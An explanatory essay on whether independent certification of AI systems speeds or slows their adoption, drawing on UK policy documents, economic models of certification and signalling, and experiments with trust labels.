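# Does third-party safety certification speed or slow the adoption of AI systems?

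## The claim that certification speeds AI adoption

Third-party certification is a statement, by a body independent of both maker and buyer, that a system or an organisation meets a stated standard. Testing laboratories have long certified electrical goods, as classification societies have ships, and auditors now vouch for the security of cloud software. For some years governments, accountancy firms and AI researchers have argued that AI needs something similar, partly for safety and partly because they expect people and firms to adopt AI faster once it has been independently certified.

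Critics expect certification to slow adoption because it costs money and takes time, which burdens small suppliers most. The dispute is hard to follow partly because it mixes the question of whether a certificate changes how many people use an AI system with the question of whether it accurately describes the system's risk. A certificate might raise sales even if it is worthless as evidence of safety, while an accurate one might lower sales by alerting buyers to a danger they had never considered.

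### The vocabulary

*AI assessments*, a 2025 policy paper from ACCA, an accountancy body, and EY, an audit firm, lists "assurance", "audit" and "certification" among the terms that policy texts sometimes treat as interchangeable. The differences matter because a study of audits may provide no evidence about certification.

Assurance is a broad term for measuring and communicating how trustworthy a system is. A developer can do this without an outsider, for example by testing its own chatbot for dangerous advice and publishing the results. An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against set criteria, and it may or may not end in a certificate. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of software that screens job applicants. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and gives the employer the rates without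 a pass or fail. Certification ends in a pass, as when a certifier examines how a company manages its AI and certifies that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. Accreditation is the formal approval of a certifier by a higher body. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, was piloting accreditation of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers when the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

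Adoption means how many people or firms use AI systems, and how much they use them. The consumer-goods company Unilever had around 50 AI systems when it began checking them systematically and hundreds two years later, according to *How assurance helps to support AI adoption* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales. Entry is the number of suppliers and products on offer. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counted 5,862 AI companies in the country, up from 3,713 a year earlier. The two need not move together. If a rule drives out half the suppliers and all their customers switch to the remaining ones, entry falls but adoption stays the same.

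### Models, applications and organisations

It also matters whether the certifier examined a model, an application or an organisation's procedures. A model is the trained network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and an examiner can measure how often it refuses to explain how to build a weapon. An application is a product built around a model for a particular purpose. If the application is a hiring tool, the useful measurements are of its errors among real applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's procedures, meaning its risk registers, sign-offs and incident reports. A company can hold that certificate without any outsider having tested any of its products.

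Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, scored ten existing schemes, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance but gave it no credit for evidence of real-world impact or as a market signal. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer mark, scored strongly as a market signal. They add that a system can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's rules for high-risk AI and the main American risk framework without measurably benefiting its users.

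A certificate for a model alone has the opposite weakness. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole. They write about frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Risk from these systems depends on the model, the hardware and the company's governance together, and a model can do harm before its developer releases it, so they want auditors to examine the whole developer. They also hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model too.

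Buyers probably make a cruder mistake than either of these. They see that a vendor is "certified" and assume the certifier assessed its product, when it assessed the vendor's paperwork.

### Who makes the claim, and how

The British government makes the claim most plainly, arguing in its roadmap that assurance "can increase confidence in AI systems, supporting AI adoption and economic growth". A ministerial statement of the same day, the UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), makes the stronger claim that a world-leading assurance market "will build confidence in and drive adoption of AI". American policy is more guarded. EY (2025) quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as saying that rigorous evaluations can be "a critical tool" for measuring how reliable AI is in regulated industries, but this does not address adoption.

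Accountants like to compare certification to a car's brakes. ICAEW, an accountancy body, quotes a speaker at its own conference as saying "the better the brakes, the faster you can go". Drivers with bad brakes do have a reason to go slowly, but they can feel how well the brakes work, while the buyer of a certified AI system has to take someone else's word that it is safe. Accountants would also sell many of the certificates, which doesn't refute the claim but is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

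Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of how the effect would work. If one credible auditor has examined a frontier system, companies and government agencies can rely on that assessment instead of each running its own, and AI can spread beyond the few firms with the expertise to check it. They also cite aviation, where American industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. This is good evidence of what the industry believed at the time, but it does not measure the standards' effect.

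Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue, slightly differently, that buyers cannot tell a careful AI company from one that copies its language. Buyers therefore trust every company's promises less, and the careful company cannot charge more for its care. In a survey they cite of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 27% felt they had the in-house expertise to judge those practices. They argue that independent certification would let buyers and investors reward the better firms. This argument is mainly about which suppliers win business, and it could be true even if total AI use stayed the same.

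The British plan to improve AI assurance excludes certification of AI products. The government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: professional certification for the people who do it, certification of the processes they use, and accreditation of the firms that employ them. It chose to start with the people. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, published in June 2026 by BCS, the professional body for IT, reported that BCS was leading a group to build that profession. Three months later, according to techUK's *One year on*, the group was still working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of what information assessors need. This work might eventually improve certificates, but it does not give hesitant buyers a mark to look for on an AI system.

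### What the British figures measure

British officials cite figures whenever they make this claim. According to the roadmap, more than 524 companies work in AI assurance in the UK, they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the total could pass £18.8 billion by 2035. These figures measure the size of the assurance industry, not how much the industry increases AI use.

The count of firms comes from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024). Of the 524 firms, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, 84 are assurance specialists and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. Developers are therefore the largest group, and a developer checking its own product is not a third party. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion.

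Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years. From £1.01 billion in 2024, that means growth of between 18 and 19 per cent a year. The £18.8 billion projection requires about 30 per cent a year and assumes that barriers to widespread AI adoption fall. Because this forecast uses adoption as an input to estimate the size of the assurance market, it isn't evidence that assurance drives adoption. The UK government's press release *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade* comes close to making that claim in its headline, although the £6.5 billion is the projected size of the assurance market.

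DSIT calls assurance "a derivative product", meaning that more use of AI is likely to produce more demand for assurance. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, likewise attributes the growth in assurance to growing AI use. Assurance may still have some effect on adoption, but a rise in both is very weak evidence of this. The assurance industry could also grow because heavy paperwork forces AI companies to hire assurance firms.

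### The links in the argument

Taken apart, the claim needs four things to be true.

1. Buyers hold back from AI because they fear harm.
2. A certificate changes what they believe about that harm.
3. The changed belief leads them to use the system.
4. The cost of certification removes less supply than the added trust adds demand.

DSIT found that both the public and the firms deploying AI had limited awareness of its risks, which weakens the argument that certification speeds adoption by easing fear of harm. People who are unaware of a risk are not avoiding AI because of it. However, firms that already deploy AI are poor evidence of what holds back hesitant buyers. Buyers may also hold back for reasons that certification does not address, such as price or the lack of a suitable task. Brundage and colleagues' version of the argument is stronger on this point because it also applies to buyers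 who are not afraid but find it expensive to check whether a system is safe.

A certificate can change a buyer's beliefs only if the buyer notices it, roughly understands it and trusts its issuer. DSIT's consultants held focus groups with 35 members of the public, who said they judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth, or a certificate or quality mark. This offers some limited support for the claim, but it also suggests that a certificate competes with brands that the largest developers already have. Experiments that show people AI systems with and without a seal test the effect on beliefs more directly. Professional customers can have a more concrete need for outside assurance. MindBridge, which sells AI tools to auditors, has an outside firm audit its algorithms every year, and its chief technology officer told the ICAEW conference that some clients lacked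 the experience to understand what the tools were doing.

Even advocates of certification worry that believing a system is safe may not lead people to use it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that price, convenience, speed or brand still drives many decisions, and they propose writing certification into procurement rules, investors' checks and insurance prices. Certificates would then influence more decisions, but that does not mean they would speed adoption. If a hospital group may buy only certified software, it will move its orders from uncertified suppliers to certified ones, but it may not buy more software overall. The paper's own precedent is SOC 2, an independent audit of how a company protects customer data. Its adoption accelerated without any law after large customers began to demand it, but that does not show that customers bought more software as a result.

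Certification can also be expensive. The roadmap mentions the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for the security of IT products, which took six months to a year on average and which many firms avoided because of the expense. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something, and that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones will bear a cost their rivals avoid. Frontier Economics' *AI regulation* summarises earlier modelling for the British government, which found that consumer trust could offset the costs of regulation "to an extent", but that modelling was about regulation rather than voluntary certificates.

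As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 firms are considering an AI tool and fear holds 300 of them back. If a certificate convinces half of those 300, and half of the convinced firms buy the tool, certification adds 75 customers. Suppose also that the other 700 would have bought the tool anyway, but certification raises its price and delays its launch. If 11 per cent of them drop out as a result, 77 customers are lost, and certification has slowed adoption slightly. The gain depends on multiplying the share of firms held back by fear, the share of those that the certificate convinces, and the share of the convinced that buy. It is therefore small if any of these shares is low, while the higher price and the delay affect every buyer.

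Certification could also support adoption more slowly, by preventing accidents, which avoids most of these difficulties. Brundage and colleagues note that a notorious accident can set back a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Certification that prevents such an accident protects adoption even if it persuades no buyers, but it can only do this if the certificates are accurate.

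### Three accounts of what a certificate does

Most advocates treat a certificate as a signal of quality. In economics, a signal is a costly act that shows a supplier is good because a bad supplier would find it too expensive. In Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applies this idea to investors, arguing that a company that adopts assurance can show them it has cut the risk of an expensive failure. On this account, certificates raise adoption by providing information about quality, which they can do only if careless suppliers cannot easily get them.

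Sceptics see certification as a barrier to entry, because newcomers must pay for it before they can sell and the cost weighs more on small firms. The American Enterprise Institute commentary *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* argues that established companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb approval costs much more easily than startups can, and that a certificate of safety offers "at most a false sense of security". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) had already described licensing as impractical and anti-competitive. Both commentaries are about government permission to operate, so the argument applies to voluntary certificates only where buyers refuse to deal with uncertified suppliers, which makes the voluntary scheme work much like a licence.

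A certificate can also protect its holder in court. The standard of care for deploying frontier AI is unsettled, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and a company that relied on a recognised audit can later show that it acted reasonably. Legislators can also create a safe harbour, a rule that shields a firm from some or all liability if it meets a stated condition. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, by the insurer Armilla AI, describes SB 813, a California bill to exempt developers from tort liability (the duty to pay for harm they cause) if independent panels had approved their models. Such a rule could increase adoption because firms would fear lawsuits less, even if no user saw the certificate and the panels learned nothing about the risk.

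A single certificate can work as a signal, a barrier and a legal shield at once, but each role should have different effects. If certificates work as signals, careful small firms should gain from them. If they work as barriers, small firms should disappear. If they work as legal shields, demand for them should follow changes in liability law more closely than changes in public trust.

### What would count as evidence

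To show that certification speeds adoption, a study has to find more total use of AI than there would have been without certification. The cleanest design randomly assigns who sees a certificate and then records what people buy or use. If that experiment is not possible, the next best design compares products covered by a certification rule with similar products that are not. Survey answers about trust are weaker evidence, since people may say they trust a certified system and then use whatever is cheapest. Growth in sales of certified products is also weak evidence unless someone has checked that those sales did not replace sales of uncertified ones.

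Unilever's AI systems multiplied while an outside firm was assessing them for efficacy and fairness, but the assessments may not have caused the growth. A company that expects to run hundreds of AI systems has good reason to hire an assessor early, so Unilever may have hired one because it already planned to expand.

Evidence that certification slows adoption would consist of later launches, higher prices, withdrawn products and, in the end, fewer users than in a comparable market without the requirement. Fewer suppliers alone would not be enough. A year of testing delays every user by a year, but the product may then spread further than it would have without certification, so the same scheme can appear to slow adoption when measured after one year and to speed it when measured after five.

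Testing whether certificates accurately reflect risk requires records of how often certified systems fail compared with uncertified ones, and of how often certifiers issue a false pass, meaning a certificate for a system that does not meet the standard. Sales figures are a poor substitute. Customers may eventually stop buying a product that fails them, but sales may not reflect external harm, which falls on people who neither made nor bought the system, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty hiring tool.

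## What economic theory predicts

Since 1970, economists have modelled markets where buyers cannot observe quality, and certification is one of the remedies they have studied. Their predictions about how much it helps differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about what buyers believe and what the certifier wants. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this work, much of which applies to AI.

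A numerical example makes the arguments easier to compare. Suppose a market offers 100 AI systems, each with the same number of potential customers. Some systems are sound and the rest are unsound. After paying the price, a buyer gains 10 from a sound system and loses 40 from an unsound one. Suppliers know which kind they have, but buyers know only the share of systems that are sound, s. A buyer's expected gain is therefore 10s − 40(1 − s), or 50s − 40. This is positive only when more than 80 per cent of systems are sound, so careful buyers otherwise stay out.

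### The market for lemons

If 70 of the 100 systems are sound, a buyer expects to lose 5 on a purchase, so nobody buys. The suppliers of the 70 sound systems make no sales, although each system would have been worth 10 to a customer.

A price cut of 5 would let buyers break even only if sound systems stayed on the market, and Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* why they may not. Sound systems probably cost more to build, so suppose their suppliers can cut the price by at most 3, while suppliers of unsound systems can cut it by 8. At a cut of 5, only unsound systems remain, and a buyer who understands this expects to lose 35. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, explains that sellers of good products generally leave when the lowest price they would accept is higher than the value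 of an average product to buyers.

In Akerlof's own, more extreme example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2 and is worth three quarters of p to a buyer. This is less than p at every price, so no cars are sold.

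He also pointed out that when one seller improves its quality, most of the reward goes to sellers as a group. In a market of 100 suppliers, one that makes its unsound system sound raises the share of sound systems by one percentage point, and its 99 competitors share the benefit. This is a reason to expect suppliers to invest too little in safety even when buyers care about it.

All of this assumes that buyers know how common lemons are. That is doubtful for AI, since DSIT found limited awareness of risk in Britain. A buyer who believes that 95 per cent of systems are sound when only 70 per cent are will buy, and will lose 5 on average. Telling this buyer the true share would reduce adoption. Experimenters can use laboratory markets to test whether real people behave like Akerlof's buyers.

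### Adding a test

Suppose a certifier now tests all 100 systems for free and passes 95 per cent of sound systems and 20 per cent of unsound ones. In the market with 70 sound systems, 66.5 sound and 6 unsound systems pass on average. About 92 per cent of certified systems are therefore sound, a buyer can expect to gain 5.9, and buyers enter. Adoption rises from zero to 72.5 systems. Advocates of certification have this case in mind, and they are right that certification increases adoption here.

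A lax test that passes 80 per cent of unsound systems certifies 24 of them, and only about 73 per cent of certified systems are sound. A careful buyer who knows this does not buy, but one who trusts the certificate does, and loses about 3.3 on average. If all buyers trust the certificate, they adopt 90.5 systems, more than under the accurate test.

The effect on adoption reverses if 90 of the 100 systems are sound. Without a test, buyers adopt all 100. The accurate test fails 4.5 sound systems and 8 unsound ones, and buyers reject all 12.5 because only 36 per cent of them are sound. Use falls to 87.5 systems, but the buyers' total gain rises from 500 to 775.

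| Sound systems at the start | Test | Systems in use | Unsound systems in use | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | accurate (passes 20% of unsound) | 72.5 | 6 | 425 |
| 70 | borderline (passes 55% of unsound) | 83 | 16.5 | 5 |
| 70 | lax (passes 80%), careful buyers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | lax (passes 80%), trusting buyers | 90.5 | 24 | −295 |
| 90 | none | 100 | 10 | 500 |
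| 90 | accurate (passes 20% of unsound) | 87.5 | 2 | 775 |

In theory, an accurate safety certificate speeds adoption where well-founded fear has kept people from buying, and slows it where people were already buying. Buyers are better off in both cases, so adoption is a poor measure of whether certification has done any good.

The borderline test is the least accurate one that careful buyers will still accept. It leads to more adoption than the accurate test but leaves buyers with almost no gain. Anyone who judged certifiers by how much they increased adoption would therefore prefer it.

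### Signals and fees

Certifiers charge for their work, and paying the fee might itself signal quality. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed why a signal must cost good sellers less than bad ones, because if it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice and buyers learn nothing.

In Spence's job-market example, employers cannot tell weak workers, who produce 1, from strong workers, who produce 2. Education does not raise anyone's output, but y units of it cost a weak worker y and a strong worker only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Weak workers skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and strong workers get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, so employers are right to believe that educated workers are strong.

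An accurate signal can still be wasteful. If y* is 1.5 and half the workers are strong, a strong worker ends up with 1.25 and a weak one with 1. Without education as a signal, employers would pay everyone the average of 1.5. The signal leaves both groups worse off because, in this example, the information changes only who gets paid what. Information about AI systems, by contrast, also keeps buyers away from unsound ones.

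Suppose a supplier pays 200 for a test, whether or not its system passes, and earns 2 from each customer, and that customers buy only certified systems. With the accurate test, a supplier of a sound system expects to earn 1.9 per customer, so applying is profitable if it has more than about 105 customers. A supplier of an unsound system expects only 0.4 per customer and needs more than 500. Between these sizes, only suppliers of sound systems apply, and the fee works as Spence's signal. Above 500 customers, both kinds of supplier apply despite the fee. Below about 105, neither does, so the fee is a barrier to entry even for suppliers of sound systems.

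With the lax test, an unsound supplier expects 1.6 per customer and needs 125 customers to cover the fee. The fee then separates sound from unsound suppliers only among those with between 105 and 125 customers. Raising it would drive out more small firms without making the certificate much more informative, because a fee can separate suppliers only to the extent that the test does. Certificates for paperwork look weak by this standard, since writing a risk register probably costs a careless company about as much as it costs a careful one.

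Suppliers that cannot pay for certification may suffer even if buyers have no rule against uncertified products. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim found that certification can make the uncertified part of a market collapse, and that most of the resulting harm comes from this collapse, with less from the direct cost of certification. This can happen in the running example. Suppose 90 of the 100 systems are sound, but 30 suppliers, 27 of them with sound systems, cannot afford the fee. The other 70 take the accurate test and about 9 fail. Buyers cannot tell the failed systems from the untested ones, and only 78 per cent of this mixed group is sound, so they stop buying any of these systems.

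The 27 sound suppliers lose their customers even though their systems have not changed. Use falls from 100 systems to about 61, and the buyers' total gain rises only from 500 to 542.5. With one customer per system, that improvement disappears if each test costs more than about 0.6.

### Why good suppliers do not simply publish their results

Good suppliers might not need a certification scheme if they could publish verified test results themselves. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that they would all do so. Suppose five developers have systems that fail 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times in a hundred, and each can publish its rate for free. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average of 3, so the developer with a rate of 1 gains by publishing. Buyers then assume that the other four average 3.5, which gives the developer with a rate of 2 a reason to publish. This process, which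 economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer is silent, and buyers can work out its failure rate from its silence.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and several of them fit AI badly. One is that sellers know the quality of their own products completely. Another is that quality lies on a single scale, but a chatbot can be good at refusing dangerous requests and bad at medical advice. The result also assumes that buyers know the range of quality on offer and draw the right conclusion when a developer publishes nothing, but buyers who never notice the omission will not penalize the developer for it.

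Cost alone can stop the process early. Suppose publishing costs a developer as much as a reduction of 0.6 failures per hundred is worth to it. The developers with rates of 1, 2 and 3 still publish. The developer with a rate of 4 would be assumed to have a rate of 4.5 if it stayed silent, so publishing would improve its apparent rate by only 0.5. It therefore stays silent, as does the developer with a rate of 5. Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that when cost is the only reason for silence, a law forcing everyone to disclose produces more disclosure than is best for society.

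Firms may also stay silent to protect their profits. Two competing firms may both hide their quality because disclosing it would start a price war. Dranove and Jin also give the example of cigarette makers, who were reluctant to disclose long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would reduce demand for all cigarettes. Similarly, an AI developer that advertised its low rate of dangerous answers would remind customers that AI systems give such answers, which could reduce demand for all of them.

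Compulsory disclosure can overcome these motives, but it may also discourage testing. A drug company that must publish every finding about side effects has a reason to study them less, and an AI developer would likewise have a reason to avoid testing for dangerous abilities. A law that requires disclosure of only some kinds of quality can also lead firms to improve those and neglect the rest. An outside certifier that decides which tests to run would prevent developers from avoiding such testing, but only if the certifier wants to look for problems.

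### Minimum standards

A government can instead ban the sale of anything below a minimum quality. The economist Leland modelled such rules in 1979 and found that they raise welfare in some markets where buyers can't judge quality before they buy. He also found that an industry allowed to set its own standard is likely to set it too high, since high standards keep out competitors and so benefit the firms already in the market.

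Later work weakened the case for minimum standards. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that lemons problems are general in these markets but showed that they do not by themselves justify a minimum standard, which may or may not be desirable. Berk and van Binsbergen (2019), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, modelled charlatans, professionals who sell a service they do not deliver. Under their assumptions, removing some charlatans makes consumers worse off because the remaining producers face less competition. The producers gain, which Berk and van Binsbergen think probably explains why such regulation exists.

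According to the economics blog Healthcare Economist, Leland thought certification would probably do better than licensing. Certification leaves uncertified products on sale for people who can tolerate failure, while licensing would remove that choice. In the market with 70 sound systems, only about 13 per cent of those that fail the accurate test are sound. A hobbyist who loses 1 from an unsound system, because he can delete it and try another, still expects to gain about 0.4 by picking a system that failed. Certification's advantage is largest when failures hurt only the buyer.

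### What the certifier chooses to reveal

The test in the example has fixed error rates, but a real certifier can choose how much to reveal. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier with no competitors and found that, in a class of markets, its most profitable policy is to reveal only whether quality is above a minimal standard. The certifier can still take a large share of the value that trade creates.

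A certifier can profit without testing anything if buyers distrust suppliers that have no certificate. Suppose 90 of the 100 systems are sound, and a monopoly certifier passes every applicant untested. If buyers assume that a supplier without a certificate is hiding something terrible, every supplier needs one. Each earns 2 per customer with the certificate and nothing without it, so the certifier can charge almost 2 per customer. Use stays at 100 systems and buyers learn nothing, but the certifier takes nearly all the suppliers' profit. The buyers' belief can even be correct, as in the version in *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026), where only the very worst supplier declines to pay.

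With 70 sound systems, a certificate given to every system would not persuade careful buyers, so the certifier has to reject some unsound ones. If it earns a fee for each certificate it issues, it has no reason to reject more than it must. It would earn more from the borderline test, which produces 83 certificates, than from the accurate test, which produces 72.5.

In Lizzeri's model, sellers cannot change their quality. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers choose how much to invest in quality, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest. Celik and Strausz instead let buyers adjust how much they buy to the quality they expect, and let sellers be unsure of their own quality. In their model, a monopoly certifier reveals everything the sellers already know by offering the same certificate at many prices and making public the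 price each seller paid. Sellers with better prospects choose higher prices, so buyers can infer quality from the price.

The same certifier supplies too little new information from testing. Sellers with better prospects gain more from an informative test, so if the certifier offers one to weaker sellers, it must leave stronger sellers more profit to stop them from taking the same deal. In the paper's example, total value is 1/4 without certification, 1/3 when the certifier reveals only what sellers already know, and 1/2 when testing reveals true quality. The certifier's most profitable scheme in that example involves no testing. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should focus on encouraging certifiers to gather new information. This seems especially relevant to AI, where developers often do not know what their own systems will do.

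Certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, typically keep exact results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*, a paper on pass-or-fail labels. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2022) found that a certifier's most profitable design discloses quality only partially. More precise testing does not always solve this problem. They also found that a regulator who wants maximum transparency would choose a less precise test.

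Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but Dranove and Jin report that it can also do harm by letting suppliers shop around for a certificate. In the market with 70 sound systems, suppose three certifiers each offer the accurate test, their errors are independent, and failures stay secret. An unsound system that tries all three has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one. The buyers' total gain then falls from 425 to about 114, although every certifier is as accurate as before. A rule that made every failed attempt public would prevent this.

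Concern for reputation does not reliably keep certifiers honest either. A model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, which Dranove and Jin describe, predicts that rating agencies inflate ratings more when more customers take them at face value. Many AI buyers cannot check a certificate themselves. If they trust it anyway, a lax certificate will increase adoption, and certifiers will profit from issuing it.

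### Harm to people outside the sale

Suppose each unsound system in use also does 60 of damage to outsiders, on top of the buyer's loss of 40. The total damage is then 100, so counting everyone, a sale is worthwhile on average only if about 91 per cent of systems are sound. Buyers will still buy when 80 per cent are sound, because they do not count the harm to others.

In the market with 90 sound systems, the accurate test cuts this external harm from 600 to 120. In the market with 70, nobody bought before certification, so there was no external harm. Certification with the accurate test leads buyers to start buying, but 6 unsound systems come into use and cause 360 of external harm, which offsets most of the buyers' gain of 425. With the borderline test, the external harm would be 990 and the buyers' gain only 5. Certification that speeds adoption can therefore increase total harm even when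 every buyer is right to trust it.

Buyers will also pay too little for better tests. Suppose an improved test would pass 10 per cent of unsound systems instead of 20. In the market with 70 sound systems, it would keep 3 more unsound systems out of use, saving buyers 120 and outsiders 180. If the improvement costs 200, it is worth making, but buyers would pay at most 120 for it and the certifier has no way to charge the outsiders.

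When a harm falls entirely on other people, buyers will pay nothing for certification against it. A company that uses a language model to write software loses nothing directly if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers. The company wants a certificate that the model writes good code, and a certifier who sells only what customers ask for will test that. This is the main weakness in the hope that demand for trust will fund safety testing. Buyers will pay for tests of the risks they bear, but the most serious risks of advanced AI fall largely on other people.

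Some buyers care about outsiders, and a large company may fear bad publicity. A disaster could also reduce demand for every developer's products, so the industry has a shared reason to prevent one. But each developer bears the full cost of its precautions and shares the benefit with its competitors, as Akerlof's sellers do. Liability law can make firms take more of the harm into account, and so can a rule that requires the test whether or not customers want it.

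### Two models of investment in AI safety

Economists and computer scientists have recently modelled the effects of requiring a certain level of safety when one company builds a general AI model and others adapt it for particular uses. Certifiers have a role under such a rule because somebody must check that firms obey it. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about weak requirements.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled two companies, a generalist that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it. The companies first agree how to split the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The generalist then chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it contributes.

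With the simplest cost and revenue figures and an equal split of revenue, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's final product to reach 0.49, just below the existing level. The generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. Safety falls to 0.49, all of it supplied by the specialist, who barely breaks even, while the generalist's profit rises to 0.245. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, for every revenue split that gives both sides something, some weak requirement on the specialist alone lowers safety.

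Requirements on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. A simple promise would not achieve this, because once the generalist had invested, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. Regulation prevents this, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it. A contract requiring certificates from both companies might do the same, provided the certificates were accurate.

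In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a minimum safety standard does not backfire. One provider sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the provider's language model to answer customers. The firms bear the cost of accidents, for instance when a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation. Both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. A standard below the level of safety the firms already achieve changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety.

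Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simplified costs and to its not modelling competition and bargaining directly. In Laufer and colleagues' formulas, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so a generalist that cuts its own investment ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A requirement on the specialist removes this penalty by forcing the specialist to fill the gap. Tsoy's firms fill the gap up to their preferred level with or without a rule, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to cut its investment. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its fees after investing, and a less safe model brings lower fees, whereas Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split beforehand.

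The better assumption probably depends on the product. A large software company with its own data and engineers may be able to bring a poor model up to the level it wants. A small firm that only adds instructions to someone else's chatbot is much less able to do this, so the backfiring result is a greater concern for rules aimed at such firms.

Tsoy's model also suggests that certification might help most when applied to the provider, which may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the resulting benefit when it negotiates fees. The firms would collectively pay for a safer AI model, but each of them bargains alone. As long as the firms are also investing in safety, a moderate audit requirement on the provider raises the industry's total profit but leaves the final products no safer, because the firms cut their own safety work to match. The products become safer only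 if the requirement raises the provider's safety above the level the firms were aiming for. Total profit can still rise then, but only if competition is not too intense or the provider's bargaining power is low. Strict requirements reduce profits, and Tsoy warns that they might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

These results assume perfect enforcement by a well-designed audit, so they don't cover certifiers who make mistakes or sell lenient certifications. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, and the main measure of welfare leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. The firms' target level of safety depends on how much accidents cost them. If the harm falls on strangers who cannot trace it back to the firm, the firm bears no cost and its target level of safety is zero.

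## Experiments on whether a seal makes people use an AI system

Economic models of certification assume that buyers notice a certificate and interpret it sensibly. Since about 2023, researchers have tested this mostly by describing AI systems to people, with and without a seal, and asking how much they would trust and use them. The seal's effects range from large to undetectable. Another experiment, which paid people for correct decisions, suggests that better information is more likely to change which AI systems people use than how often they use them.

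### Labels that raised intentions

The most favourable results come from three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 128 people, most of them young and living in Germany, imagined applying to a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Half of them also saw a simple label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation. Everyone then rated statements such as "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future" from 1 to 7. The label raised intention to use by 1.10 points and trust by slightly less.

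The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The simple label raised intention by 2.21 points and the detailed one by 2.46. The simple label's effect was twice as large as in the first experiment, even though the scenario was the same. Small samples recruited through social media probably don't give stable estimates.

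For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 846 people from an online panel to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated two AI systems, which either judged applications for jobs and degree courses or recommended music and television series. In one group, one of the two systems carried the detailed label, and in the other, neither did. Intention to use the labelled system averaged 4.04, against 3.40 for the same system without the label. The label's effect did not detectably depend on the stakes.

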